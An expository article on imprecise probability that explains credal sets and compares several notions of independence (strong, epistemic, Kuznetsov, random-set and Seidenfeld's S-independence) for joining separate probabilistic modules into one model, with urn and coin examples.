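# Independence for Imprecise Probabilities and the Building of World Models from Separate Parts

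## Beliefs as sets of probabilities, and why precise models combine easily

Probability theory usually represents an agent's uncertainty with a single probability distribution, which assigns each possibility a number so that the numbers sum to one. The theory of imprecise probability uses a set of distributions instead. An agent who knows only that a coin is roughly fair can hold every distribution that gives heads a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, without choosing one. The philosopher Isaac Levi called such sets credal sets, and the statistician Peter Walley developed a general theory around the idea in a 1991 book.

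A large model may combine smaller ones made by different people or learning algorithms. For example, a model of an electricity grid might combine a model of the weather with a model of demand. When each model is a single probability distribution, the standard way to combine them relies on statements of independence. Two quantities are independent if learning about one doesn't change the probabilities of the other. Credal sets are harder to combine because "independent" has more than one meaning for them.

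### One coin, many distributions

Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, define a credal set as a nonempty, closed, convex set of distributions. For the coin, "closed" means that the set includes its endpoints, where the chance of heads is exactly 0.4 or exactly 0.6. "Convex" means that the set includes every mixture of its members. For example, if someone picks with equal probability between a 0.4 coin and a 0.6 coin, the overall chance of heads is 0.5, so the set must include that distribution too. Quaeghebeur (2026), in the summer-school course *Imprecise probability foundations*, counts any nonempty set of distributions as a credal set, but below, credal sets are always closed and convex.

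The extreme points of a credal set are the members that are not mixtures of other members. The coin set has two, 0.4 and 0.6. With three outcomes, a credal set can be drawn as a region inside a triangle, and if the region has straight sides, its extreme points are its corners. One of Quaeghebeur's examples starts from the distribution (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) over three outcomes A, B and O, gives it a weight of two thirds, and lets the remaining third be divided among the outcomes in any way. This gives a smaller triangle with corners (1/2, 1/6, 1/3), (1/6, 1/2, 1/3) and (1/6, 1/6, 2/3). The coin set has the same form, with a weight of four fifths on a fair coin and one fifth left free. If all of the weight is free, the set contains every distribution and is called vacuous, which represents complete ignorance.

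The lower expectation of a quantity is its smallest expected value over the set, and the upper expectation is the largest. A bet that wins 10 on heads and loses 10 on tails has expected value 20p − 10, where p is the chance of heads. Since p ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, the lower expectation is −2 and the upper expectation is 2. Expected value is linear in the distribution, so checking the extreme points is enough. In the triangle above, a quantity worth 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for O has expected values 1/6, −1/6 and −1/2 at the three corners, so its lower expectation is −1/2. The lower and upper probabilities of an event are the lower and upper expectations of a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. For heads they are 0.4 and 0.6.

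A second variable is a witness's report of the toss, which is correct with probability 0.8 whichever way the coin lands. Each member of the coin set now gives a joint distribution over toss and report. Summing out the toss from each joint distribution gives a marginal distribution for the report, and the set of these marginals is the marginal credal set. The probability of a report of "heads" is 0.2 + 0.6p, which ranges from 0.44 to 0.56.

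Conditioning also works member by member. When the report "heads" comes in, the agent applies Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set, leaving out any that gave the report probability zero, and keeps the results. The new chance of heads is 0.8p / (0.8p + 0.2(1 − p)), which ranges from 8/11 (about 0.73) to 6/7 (about 0.86). Cozman (2013) notes in *Robustness analysis of Bayesian networks with local convex sets of distributions* that it is enough to update the extreme points and take all mixtures of the results.

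Keeping only the intervals and discarding the set of probabilities loses information, as Quaeghebeur's blood-group example shows. A cheap test cannot tell group A from group B, and among eight patients it finds five who are "A or B", one AB and two O. The share of A can then be anything from 0 to 5/8, with B making up the rest of the 5/8. One treatment has effectiveness 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.1 for A, B, AB and O; another has 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8. Both have an expected effectiveness between 0.425 and 0.4875, so the intervals alone do not distinguish them. But the first treatment is most effective when all five unresolved patients are B, which is when the second is least effective. This matters for joining models because any link between two variables is a feature of the joint distributions in the set, and a list of separate intervals leaves it out.

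### Two ways to read the set

Many people first take a set of probabilities to mean that one distribution is correct and the agent does not know which. On this reading, the coin has a definite chance of heads, somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. To answer a question, the agent runs the model with every candidate distribution and checks how much the answer changes, so researchers often call this the "sensitivity analysis" interpretation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the agent's state of belief to a committee in which each distribution is one member's complete opinion.

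Walley's theory starts from behaviour instead. Miranda explains it in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions* with a game-show contestant, Jack, who draws a ball from an urn and wins 10,000 euros for green, 5,000 for red and nothing for black. The lower expectation of this gamble is the price below which Jack will buy it, and the upper expectation is the price above which he will sell it. If Jack knows only that there are no black balls, he should pay up to 5,000, because he cannot lose, and a cautious Jack will pay no more, because every ball might be red. By the same reasoning, he will sell only above 10,000. Between those prices he neither buys nor sells. If the two prices are equal, they form a single fair price, and if this is true for every gamble, Jack's beliefs are described by one ordinary probability distribution.

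Jack's prices cannot be arbitrary. Miranda adds a gamble that pays 9,000 for black, 5,000 for red and nothing for green. If Jack will pay 5,000 for the original gamble and 5,500 for the new one, he spends 10,500 to win at most 10,000. Walley's requirement of coherence rules this out, along with prices lower than Jack's other commitments imply he would pay. Any coherent system of lower expectations corresponds to a closed convex set of distributions, which is again a credal set. Here the set summarises what Jack will accept, and none of its members has to be the correct distribution.

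Mixtures matter differently under the two readings. For someone who sets prices, adding the mixtures moves no buying or selling price, because the expected value of a mixture lies between those of its ingredients. For someone who believes in a correct distribution, the mixtures may be plainly wrong. Suppose a bag holds one coin with a 0.4 chance of heads and one with a 0.6 chance, and the agent has drawn one of them by an unknown method. An equal mixture gives heads a probability of 0.5, but neither coin has that chance. Including the mixtures doesn't change any lower or upper expectation for a single toss, but it matters quite a lot once there are two variables and a claim that they are independent.

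### Why hold such a belief at all

One motive for using sets of probabilities is that a single probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Quaeghebeur compares a coin tossed twice with a coin tossed two million times, where each landed heads half the time. The usual estimate is 1/2 for both. A defender of single distributions can reply that the difference in evidence still affects how opinions change, since one more toss would shift the opinion about the barely tested coin far more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants this but points out that it does not explain why someone might reasonably prefer to bet on the well-tested coin now.

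Learning agents provide a more structural motive for using sets of probabilities, and this motive has driven the recent interest in AI research. A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses, each a complete description of how the environment behaves, and spreads its initial probability over them. If the true environment is on the list with probability above zero, the setting is called realizable, and the learner's predictions eventually become good. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, shows what can happen when the setting is not realizable. Suppose the learner assumes that a coin has a fixed unknown bias, but sees one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, doubling each time. Its estimate of the probability of heads is (heads seen + 1) / (tosses seen + 2). After seven tosses the estimate is 2/3, just before a run of eight tails. After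 fifteen it is about 1/3, just before a run of sixteen heads. The estimate never settles, and each stretch of error is twice as long as the last.

Adding hypotheses helps only up to a point. An agent is usually part of the world it is modelling, and it cannot perfectly model something that contains it. Other agents raise a similar difficulty. Kosoy and Pathak describe a game in which Alice and Bob each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. The strategy that does well against everything in the class may lie outside it, and then at least one player faces an opponent they had ruled out. Finding a natural class without this defect is the "grain of truth" problem, which is still open in general.

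A commenter on Gelb's post questions how much of this is about complexity, since a learner can sometimes tell two hypotheses apart without being able to compute either. Suppose a hidden function returns either the size of the largest fully connected group in a graph or the size of the largest group with no connections. Both are hard to compute, but querying the function with one fully connected graph settles which it is. The reply in the thread is that such cases are contrived, and that any hypothesis class people could write down and a machine could learn is unlikely to contain an exact description of the universe. That seems right in practice, whatever one makes of the theory.

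*Correction: the last sentence above is garbled. It should read: "As a practical matter the reply seems right."*

With credal sets, a hypothesis can describe one regularity and leave the rest of the world open, though the truth still has to fit some hypothesis on the list. In the setting that Kosoy and Pathak study, each hypothesis gives a credal set over outcomes for every action, and an adversary may pick any distribution in that set. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning agents, takes hypotheses of this kind as its basic objects.

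Gelb gives an example that ties this motive to independence. Omega, a very good predictor, will ask one of two yes-no questions. All four combinations of answers are equally likely. The opponent may bet yes, bet no or refuse, and wins $1.10 for a right answer or loses $1 for a wrong one. Suppose Bob takes Omega's choice of question to be independent of the answers. He then expects to gain 5 cents from either bet, so he accepts. But whichever answers he would bet on, he is right on both questions only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega can ask one that he gets wrong. His expected result is 0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1, a loss of 47.5 cents. Ingrid refuses, because her credal set leaves the link between question and answers open and she judges each option by its lower expectation. Bob could also have avoided the loss with a single distribution that accounted for Omega's trick, but he would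 have had to think of the trick beforehand.

### Joining precise parts, and what changes with sets

For a single distribution, independence of two variables X and Y has three common definitions:

1. p(x, y) = p(x)p(y) for all values x and y.
2. p(x | y) = p(x): learning Y does not change the probabilities for X.
3. p(y | x) = p(y): learning X does not change the probabilities for Y.

These are equivalent when all the probabilities are positive. By definition p(x | y) = p(x, y) / p(y), which requires p(y) to be nonzero. If p(x, y) = p(x)p(y), then p(y) cancels and p(x | y) = p(x). Conversely, multiplying both sides of p(x | y) = p(x) by p(y) gives the product form. The same argument with X and Y exchanged covers the remaining statement.

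So a modeller can justify independence in whichever form is easiest to defend and use it in whichever form is easiest to compute with. Independence also fixes the joint probabilities, which the marginals alone can leave open. If nothing is known about how two fair coins interact, the chance of two heads can be anything from 0 (they always land differently) to 0.5 (they always land alike), but assuming independence makes it 0.25.

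Bayesian networks extend this to many variables. A network is a diagram of arrows without cycles, plus a table for each variable that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of its parents, the variables with arrows into it. The joint distribution is the product of the tables. Any joint distribution is a product of conditional probabilities if each variable may depend on all the earlier ones; under the network's independence assumptions, each table needs to include only the parents. Suppose ten witnesses report on the coin toss, and their reports are independent of one another given the result. An unrestricted joint distribution over these eleven two-valued variables needs 2,047 numbers. The network needs 21, one for the coin and two for each witness. Ten people could each supply one witness table without consulting the others, and whatever tables they chose would combine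 with the coin's table into exactly one joint distribution.

Now suppose each person supplies a credal set for each row of a table, because nobody knows the witnesses' reliability exactly. The parts then no longer determine the whole, since, according to Cozman, there are several ways to combine local credal sets into a joint one. *On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks* (2013) likewise defines two different joint credal sets from the same diagram and the same local sets. If every local set has just one member, the model is an ordinary Bayesian network and the ambiguity disappears.

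In a short forum note, *Concept splintering in Imprecise Probability*, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel traces the trouble to the definitions of independence. On this account, a concept "splinters" when definitions that are equivalent in a narrow theory are no longer equivalent in a wider one. This happens to the three statements of independence above when convex sets replace single distributions. The product form becomes one notion, and each conditional form becomes a separate, one-way notion of irrelevance.

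Suppose two coins each have a chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.6. If both chances are 0.4 and the tosses are independent, two heads have probability 0.16; if both are 0.6, the probability is 0.36. In an equal mixture of these two joint distributions, each coin has a chance of 0.5, so independence would require a probability of 0.25 for two heads, but the mixture gives 0.26. The mixture therefore does not factorise, although both of the original distributions do, and any convex set that contains those two must also contain the mixture. Anyone who joins two credal sets and calls them independent therefore has to say which of the definitions of independence for precise probabilities they mean to keep.

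## The different notions of independence and what each asserts

In *Examples of Independence for Imprecise Probabilities* (1999), Couso, Moral and Walley compare definitions of independence using examples of drawing balls from two urns. The first urn holds five red balls, two white balls and three of unknown colour. The second holds three red, three white and four of unknown colour. Someone draws one ball from each, so the first ball is red with probability between 0.5 and 0.8, and the second with probability between 0.3 and 0.7. Each interval is a module, meaning a credal set specified or learned separately for one part of the world. Most of the examples keep the same modules but change how the draws are connected and what the modeller knows about that connection.

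Below, X and Y are the two variables and K is the joint model, a set of distributions over both. K(X) and K(Y) are the marginal sets, and K(Y | x) is the set of beliefs about Y after learning that X = x.

### Products, one distribution at a time

X and Y are completely independent if every distribution p in K satisfies p(x, y) = p(x)p(y) for all values x and y. This fits the urns if their contents are fixed but unknown and neither draw affects the other. The first urn has five to eight red balls and the second has three to seven, so there are twenty possible pairs of contents. Each pair gives a product distribution, and one of the twenty is correct.

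As the two coins showed, a set like this is usually not convex. An equal mixture of two products, p(x)q(y) and p′(x)q′(y), differs from the product of its own marginals by

¼ (p(x) − p′(x)) (q(y) − q′(y)).

This is zero for all values only if the two products have the same marginal for X or the same marginal for Y. More generally, De Campos and Moral (2013, first published in 1995) prove in *Independence Concepts for Convex Sets of Probabilities* that if a convex set contains only products, at least one of its marginal sets contains a single distribution. So a modeller with two imprecise modules cannot have both complete independence and convexity.

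Strong independence of X and Y keeps K convex and requires only that every extreme point of K be a product. Mixtures of these points need not factorise. The largest strongly independent set with given modules is the strong product, the convex hull of all products of one distribution from each module. For the urns, the strong product has four extreme points, each pairing a 0.5 or 0.8 chance of red in the first urn with a 0.3 or 0.7 chance in the second.

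The terminology is inconsistent. Couso and colleagues call the condition on extreme points "independence in the selection" and use "strong independence" only for the strong product. Researchers who work on networks call the strong product the "strong extension". *Towards Privacy-Aware Bayesian Networks* (2025) adopts it as a practical choice.

The strong product fits two independent draws from urns whose contents have no known connection. Suppose instead that the seven balls of unknown colour all have the same colour. Then the chances of red from the two urns are either 0.8 and 0.7 or 0.5 and 0.3. The draws are still independent once the contents are fixed, and both extreme points of K are products, so X and Y are strongly independent. But K is much smaller than the strong product. The chance of a white ball followed by a red one is now between 0.14 and 0.15, while the strong product allows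 0.06 to 0.35.

A similar case has two identical urns, each with the contents of the first urn above. The chance of red, r, is the same for both draws, so K is the convex hull of the products that use the same r twice. Couso and colleagues call this repetition independence, and it fits repeated trials of one experiment. Here, mixtures inside a module can change the result. Suppose a bet pays 3 for red then white, 1 for two reds and nothing otherwise. Its expected value is 3r(1 − r) + r², or 3r − 2r². With r limited to 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the largest expected value is 1.12. If the modeller first makes the module convex, r can also be 0.75, and the largest expected value rises to 1.125.

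### Irrelevance, and why it has a direction

The other approach starts from learning. X is epistemically irrelevant to Y if K(Y | x) = K(Y) for every value x. This means the agent accepts the same bets about Y before and after learning the value of X. *Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance* (2017) defends this approach by arguing that when a set represents the belief, independence should be a statement about the set, not its individual elements.

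Couso and colleagues illustrate irrelevance with a third urn. Like the second, it has three red balls, three white and four of unknown colour, but those four may differ between the two urns. The second ball is drawn from the second urn if the first ball is red, and from the third if it is white. The colour of the first ball may therefore change the physical chance of red, perhaps from 0.3 to 0.7. But the modeller has the same information about both urns, so the probability interval for red on the second draw is 0.3 to 0.7 whatever the colour of the first ball.

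The irrelevant natural extension is the largest joint model that fits the modules and this one-way judgement. It contains every distribution of the form p(x)p(y | x), where p(x) comes from K(X) and each p(y | x) comes from K(Y). Because p(y | x) may vary with x, some extreme points are not products.

For ordinary probabilities, if X is irrelevant to Y, then Y is irrelevant to X. A small example shows that this fails for credal sets. Let K be the set of all joint distributions of two coins, X and Y, in which X is fair. Let a be the probability that Y lands heads when X lands heads, and b the probability that Y lands heads when X lands tails. Both a and b can be anything from 0 to 1.

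First suppose the agent learns X. Beforehand, the probability of heads for Y is (a + b)/2, which can be anything from 0 to 1, so the belief about Y is vacuous. That probability becomes a if X lands heads and b if X lands tails. Each of these can also be anything from 0 to 1, so the belief about Y is still vacuous and X is irrelevant to Y.

Now suppose the agent learns that Y landed heads. By Bayes' rule, the probability that X is heads is

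(a/2) / (a/2 + b/2) = a / (a + b),

leaving out the case where a and b are both zero. Before the observation this probability was exactly 1/2. If Y always copies X, then a = 1 and b = 0, and the new probability is 1. If Y always does the opposite, the new probability is 0. Everything in between is possible too, so the belief about X has gone from 1/2 to [0, 1]. Learning that Y landed tails has the same effect. Y is therefore relevant to X even though X is irrelevant to Y.

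Each member of K may specify a definite link between the coins, but K leaves the direction of that link open. Without knowing the direction, the agent cannot use X to predict Y. When the agent observes Y, what it indicates about X depends on which link holds. An interval dilates when it widens whatever the observation turns out to be.

The asymmetry remains when the belief about Y isn't vacuous. If a and b range only from 0.1 to 0.9, learning X leaves Y at [0.1, 0.9], while learning Y moves X from 1/2 to [0.1, 0.9]. In the three-urn example, learning the second ball's colour widens the interval for the probability that the first ball is red from 0.5–0.8 to 0.3–0.903. De Campos and Moral give an example in which one variable starts with an exact probability of 0.3. Learning the second variable changes this to an interval of about 0.21 to 0.3 or 0.3 to 0.52, depending on the value learned,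 but learning the first doesn't change the probabilities for the second.

Epistemic independence is irrelevance in both directions, and the largest joint model that satisfies it for given modules is the independent natural extension. Couso and colleagues describe the state of knowledge it fits. The modeller knows that the chance of red on the second draw is between 0.3 and 0.7 whatever the first ball was, and that the chance of red on the first is between 0.5 and 0.8 whatever the second was. The modeller knows nothing else about the mechanism, which may involve some physical interaction between the draws.

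One distribution that this allows gives red–red, red–white, white–red and white–white probabilities of 28/59, 12/59, 7/59 and 12/59. The chance of red on the second draw is 28/40, or 0.7, if the first ball is red, and 7/19, about 0.37, if it is white. The chance that the first ball is red is 0.8 if the second is red and 0.5 if the second is white. All four numbers lie within the modules' intervals, but the distribution is an extreme point of the independent natural extension that is not a product. *Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness* (2014) points out that epistemic irrelevance therefore cannot, in general, be given a sensitivity-analysis interpretation, in which each extreme point is a candidate for the correct, independent distribution.

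In *Sets of Probability Distributions and Independence*, Cozman rejects as too weak the requirement that K(Y | x) merely be the same for every x, without comparing it to K(Y). Suppose two fair coins are linked in an unknown way. Learning either result for the first coin makes the belief about the second vacuous, so the conditional sets match, even though the second coin's probability of heads was exactly 1/2 beforehand.

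Levi's confirmational irrelevance is an earlier version of the same idea. It requires the conditional set to equal the original set, while Walley's epistemic irrelevance requires equal lower expectations for every quantity. The two requirements are equivalent for closed convex sets but can differ for other sets, because adding mixtures to a set can change it without changing its lower expectations.

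Couso, Moral and Walley (2000) later reviewed six definitions in *A survey of concepts of independence for imprecise probabilities* and judged strong and epistemic independence to be the most frequently applicable.

### No judgement, and a judgement about the mechanism only

When a modeller doesn't know how two modules interact, which Couso and colleagues call unknown interaction, the free product contains every joint distribution whose marginals lie in the modules. In their example, the balls in each urn might be numbered from 1 to 10, and someone might pick one random number and take the ball with that number from both urns. Depending on the numbering, the colours could always match or always differ, so learning the first colour widens the interval for the second from 0.3–0.7 to 0–1. The free product still has one feature associated with independence: any distribution in K(X) can occur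 with any distribution in K(Y), so a modeller who learns the correct marginal for one urn learns nothing about the marginal for the other.

Random-set independence is for modules that come from incomplete observations. Suppose the balls of "unknown colour" are unpainted when someone draws them. Half the balls in the first urn are red, a fifth are white and three tenths are unpainted, so the modeller can assign probability 0.5 to the set {red}, 0.2 to {white} and 0.3 to {red, white}. The corresponding probabilities for the second urn are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The two draws are independent, so these probabilities multiply, and both balls are unpainted with probability 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. Someone then paints any unpainted ball by an unknown method and may look at the other ball before choosing the colour. The joint model contains every distribution that a painting method could produce.

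The draws are independent, but the final colours may not be. If the first ball is red, the chance that the second is red ranges from about 0.21 to 0.79, wider than the original 0.3–0.7. Couso (2007), in *Independence concepts in evidence theory*, distinguishes three conditions that together make the final colours independent: the draws are independent, the painting methods don't interact, and how one ball is painted doesn't depend on which ball came from the other urn.

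The colours can also be independent without these conditions. In another of Couso's examples, each urn holds five red and five unpainted balls, and the second ball drawn is always the same type as the first. Half the time both balls are red. Otherwise both are unpainted, and three coin tosses decide their colours: three heads gives red–red, two heads red–white, one head white–red and no heads white–white. Each ball is red with probability 3/4, and red–red has probability 1/2 + 1/16 = 9/16, which equals 3/4 × 3/4. The other combinations factorise in the same way, so the two colours are independent.

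### Kuznetsov's condition

Under V. P. Kuznetsov's definition, X and Y are independent if, for all functions f and g, the interval of expected values for f(X)g(Y) equals the product of the intervals for f(X) and g(Y). The product of [s, t] and [u, v] runs from the smallest to the largest of su, sv, tu and tv.

With the urns, let f be 1 if the first ball is red and −1 if it is white, and define g in the same way for the second ball. The expected value of f ranges from 0 to 0.6, and that of g from −0.4 to 0.4. The condition therefore requires the expected value of f × g to range from −0.24 to 0.24. The distribution with probability 28/59 for red–red gives f × g an expected value of 21/59, about 0.36, so the independent natural extension violates the condition.

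Cozman and de Campos (2014), in *Kuznetsov Independence for Interval-valued Expectations and Sets of Probability Distributions*, show that the strong product always satisfies Kuznetsov's condition. If both variables have two values, the strong product is also the largest set that satisfies it. If both have three values, a larger set can satisfy it. In one of their examples, a quantity has a lower expectation of 0 under the strong product and −14.5 under the largest set that satisfies the condition.

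### Factorisation and irrelevance come apart

De Campos and Moral organise the subject around the distinction between factorisation and irrelevance, and add that factorisation can be a property of individual distributions or of a whole set. The set K decomposes as a whole if it is the strong product of its marginal sets, which means it must include every combination of a distribution for X with one for Y. The urns whose seven unknown balls share a colour satisfy the condition on extreme points but do not decompose as a whole, because K omits the pairing of 0.8 with 0.3.

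Irrelevance depends on how the agent conditions. De Campos and Moral compare the usual rule, which keeps only the updated distributions, with their own, which also records how probable each distribution made the observation. Suppose the first ball drawn from the linked urns is red, which had a probability of 0.8 under one extreme point and 0.5 under the other. Under the usual rule, the second ball's interval is still 0.3 to 0.7, so the first ball counts as irrelevant. Under De Campos and Moral's rule, the distribution that gave red a probability of 0.8 now has more weight, so the belief has changed.

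This seems a fair complaint about the usual rule. Most people would take a red first ball as some evidence that the unknown balls are red. De Campos and Moral prove that K is the strong product exactly when both strong independence and irrelevance under their rule hold. They consider this the most appropriate definition of independence and the others only partial aspects of it.

### Which notions imply which

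We assume that every distribution in K gives every value of X and Y positive probability, and we use the usual rule for conditioning. If a closed set is completely independent, its convex hull is strongly independent, because the extreme points of the hull belong to the original set.

Strong independence in turn implies epistemic independence. Let the extreme points of K be products pᵢ(x)qᵢ(y), and take a mixture of them with weights wᵢ. Given x, the distribution of Y is still a mixture of the qᵢ, but with weights proportional to wᵢpᵢ(x). Since every pᵢ(x) is positive, we can obtain any new weights by choosing the wᵢ. K(Y | x) is therefore the set of all mixtures of the qᵢ, which is K(Y). The same argument works with X and Y exchanged. The 28/59 example shows that epistemic independence does not imply strong independence, and the example with three urns shows that one-way irrelevance does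 not imply epistemic independence.

Kuznetsov's condition also implies epistemic independence, as Cozman and de Campos prove, but neither it nor strong independence implies the other. The linked urns are strongly independent, yet they give f × g a range of 0 to 0.24, while Kuznetsov's condition requires −0.24 to 0.24. Conversely, when Kuznetsov's condition allows a set larger than the strong product, that set must have an extreme point that is not a product, so it is not strongly independent.

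For fixed modules, the largest joint models under the different judgements are nested. In order, each contained in the next, they are the strong product, the largest set that satisfies Kuznetsov's condition, the independent natural extension, the irrelevant natural extension and the free product. If random-set independence applies, its joint model lies between the last two.

Couso and colleagues note that four of the models (random-set, irrelevant, independent and strong) give the same lower and upper probabilities to any event of the form "X is in A and Y is in B". For two red balls, these are 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The differences appear for events such as "the colours match". *Sklar's Theorem in an Imprecise Setting* (2016) reports that any joint model between the strong product and the independent natural extension satisfies a weaker form of Kuznetsov's condition, in which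 at least one of the two quantities is never negative.

### When an observation may have probability zero

The proof that strong independence implies epistemic independence relied on every pᵢ(x) being positive. Suppose instead that all twenty balls are red or all twenty are white. K then has two extreme points, one giving red–red probability 1 and the other giving white–white probability 1, and both are products. But seeing a red ball rules out white–white, so the probability that the other ball is red goes from [0, 1] to exactly 1. The colours are therefore strongly independent, but neither is irrelevant to the other. De Campos and Moral use a similar pair of distributions to show how little the factorisation of each distribution can guarantee.

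One response is to test irrelevance only for observations whose lower probability is positive. Cozman warns against this in *Independence for Sets of Full Conditional Probabilities, Sets of Lexicographic Probabilities*. Consider a variable Z with three values and a credal set whose extreme points are (1/2, 1/2, 0), (1/2, 0, 1/2) and (0, 1/2, 1/2). This set carries some information about Z, since no value can have a probability above 1/2. But every value has lower probability zero, so no observation of Z qualifies for the test, and Z counts as irrelevant to everything, including an exact copy of itself.

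The usual rule tests any observation with positive upper probability and leaves out the distributions that gave it probability zero. It then matters whether the agent can learn only exact values or also facts such as "Y is not 1". De Campos and Moral require irrelevance for both kinds of observation. For example, let K be the convex hull of four distributions. In two of them, Y is certainly 1, and the chance that X is heads is 0.4 in one and 0.6 in the other. In the remaining two, Y is equally likely to be 2 or 3. One gives heads a chance of 0.4 when Y is 2 and 0.6 when Y is 3, and the other reverses these. Learning any exact value of Y leaves the chance of heads at 0.4 to 0.6, but learning only that Y is not 1 makes it exactly 0.5. This could not happen if every value of Y had positive lower probability, because a distribution that gives some quantity its lowest expected value would then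 have to do so given each value of Y, and therefore given any group of values.

Walley's natural extension is a more cautious rule for conditioning that allows every conditional distribution coherent with the joint set. If even one member of K gives y probability zero, that member puts no constraint on X after y, and the belief about X becomes vacuous. For example, in the strong product of a fair coin X and a vacuous module for Y, learning Y leaves X at 1/2 under the usual rule but makes X vacuous under natural extension, unless the modeller separately judges Y irrelevant to X.

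Levi and Walley avoid undefined cases by treating conditional probability as basic, so that p(x | y) exists even when p(y) = 0. A distribution that includes these extra values is called a full conditional probability. Factorisation is then too weak to define independence. Suppose a distribution gives probability 1 to both balls being red, but also specifies that if the second ball is white, the first is certainly white. It satisfies p(x, y) = p(x)p(y), since both sides are 1 for red–red and 0 for every other combination. Yet conditioning on the second ball being white changes the probability that the first is red from 1 to 0. Cozman shows that cases like this count as independent under complete, strong and Kuznetsov independence, so with full conditional probabilities a modeller has to state independence in terms of conditioning.

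### The notions side by side

| Notion | What it asserts | Symmetric? | About each distribution or the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judgement (free product) | The marginals lie in the modules; any link is possible | Yes | The set |
| Random-set independence | The mechanisms that select sets of possible values are independent; choices within those sets may be linked | Yes | The set |
| Epistemic irrelevance of X to Y | Learning X leaves every lower expectation for Y unchanged | No | The set |
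| Confirmational irrelevance of X to Y | Learning X leaves the set of distributions for Y unchanged, member for member | No | The set |
| Epistemic independence | Each variable is epistemically irrelevant to the other | Yes | The set |
| Kuznetsov's condition | The interval for f(X)g(Y) is the product of the intervals for f(X) and g(Y) | Yes | The set |
| Strong independence | Every extreme point is a product | Yes | Each extreme point |
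| Complete independence | Every distribution is a product | Yes | Each distribution |

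## What justifies assuming that every distribution factorises

For the two urns, the strong product puts the probability that the colours match between 0.38 and 0.62. The independent natural extension also contains a distribution under which this probability is about 0.68. Assuming that every distribution factorises without good reason therefore makes the interval too narrow, while assuming only irrelevance makes it wider than necessary if the evidence supports factorisation.

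To assume that every distribution factorises, the builder needs evidence about the mechanism, for example that the contents are fixed and the draws cannot affect each other. The builder can assume irrelevance as long as learning the first colour would not change their bets on the second.

### The dispute over mixtures

Even good evidence about the mechanism does not settle whether the set of beliefs should contain only products. Consider an equal mixture of two products, one in which each of two coins has a 0.4 probability of heads and one in which each has a 0.6 probability. The mixture gives two heads a probability of 0.26, so seeing the first coin land heads raises the probability of heads for the second from 0.5 to 0.26/0.5 = 0.52. An agent who is certain that the tosses are independent, but whose set includes all mixtures, therefore has a distribution in that set in which one toss is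 evidence about the other.

Levi defended convexity as part of suspending judgement. He argued that an agent torn between two distributions should not rule out the compromises between them, which are their weighted averages. Henry Kyburg and Michael Pittarelli objected in the 1990s that convexity excludes natural constraints such as independence, and they proposed dropping the requirement. Cozman's 2012 article *Sets of probability distributions, independence, and convexity* takes up their objection and connects it to later theories of choice among more than two options.

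Much of the disagreement seems to come from reading a credal set in two different ways. Kyburg and Pittarelli are right if its members are candidates for the correct chances. If its members are instead opinions that the agent could reasonably hold, the mixture is the opinion of someone who thinks it equally likely that both coins have bias 0.4 and that both have bias 0.6, and for that person the first toss gives information about the second.

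### Choices among three options

Preferences between pairs of options cannot settle whether every distribution must factorise. Suppose an agent prefers one bet to another when the first has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set. The first then also has a higher expected value under every mixture of those distributions, so a set and its convex hull give the same pairwise preferences. They also give the same lower and upper expectations, so a builder who needs only those can use the strong product without settling the question.

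With three options, the set and its convex hull can lead to different choices. Under Levi's criterion of E-admissibility, the agent keeps only the options that maximise expected value under at least one distribution in the set. Levi applied the criterion to convex sets, but it also works for non-convex ones.

Teddy Seidenfeld, a philosopher and statistician, used an example of such a choice to question convexity. De Bock and de Cooman (2021), in *On a notion of independence proposed by Teddy Seidenfeld*, state the principle behind it, which is that if two events are independent, it is not reasonable to pay to learn about one in order to choose between bets on the other. In their example, nobody should pay to learn the weather at the South Pole in order to choose between two treatments for a patient in a Brussels hospital.

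The two coins give a version with numbers. The agent can bet 10 on heads for the second coin, bet 10 on tails, or pay 0.10 to see the first coin and then bet 10 that the second will match it. The expected values are:

| Distribution | Bet on heads | Bet on tails | Pay to look, then bet on a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both coins 0.4, independent | −2 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Both coins 0.6, independent | 2 | −2 | 0.3 |
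| Equal mixture of the two | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

If the set contains only the two products, the agent rejects looking, because under each product one of the plain bets beats it. A plain bet also beats looking under any other product, because the value of looking before the fee is then a weighted average of the values of the two plain bets and cannot exceed the better one. But under the equal mixture looking is the best option, so an agent whose set is convex may pay for it. Pairwise comparisons do not reveal this difference. Looking beats the bet on heads under one product and loses to it under the other, so the agent has no preference between them, whether or not the set includes the mixture. The same is true of looking and the bet on tails.

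### What Seidenfeld's condition implies

De Bock and de Cooman turn the principle into a definition. An event E is S-irrelevant to an event F if, for every pair of bets on F and every positive fee, the agent rejects paying the fee to receive one bet if E occurs and the other if it doesn't. E and F are S-independent if each is S-irrelevant to the other.

For a single distribution, factorising is ordinary independence. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if F occurs and costs P(F), its fair price. Buying it only when E occurs gives an expected profit of P(E and F) − P(E)P(F). If this is positive, the agent should be willing to pay any fee below that amount to learn whether E occurs. If it is negative, the agent gains by buying only when E does not occur. For the equal mixture of coins, the expected profit is 0.26 − 0.25 = 0.01.

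De Bock and de Cooman prove that, for an agent who chooses by E-admissibility, E is S-irrelevant to F exactly when the two events are independent under every distribution in the set. S-irrelevance is then symmetric and amounts to complete independence. This is the most direct argument for assuming that every distribution factorises, because an agent who chooses by E-admissibility and will never pay for irrelevant information has to assume it.

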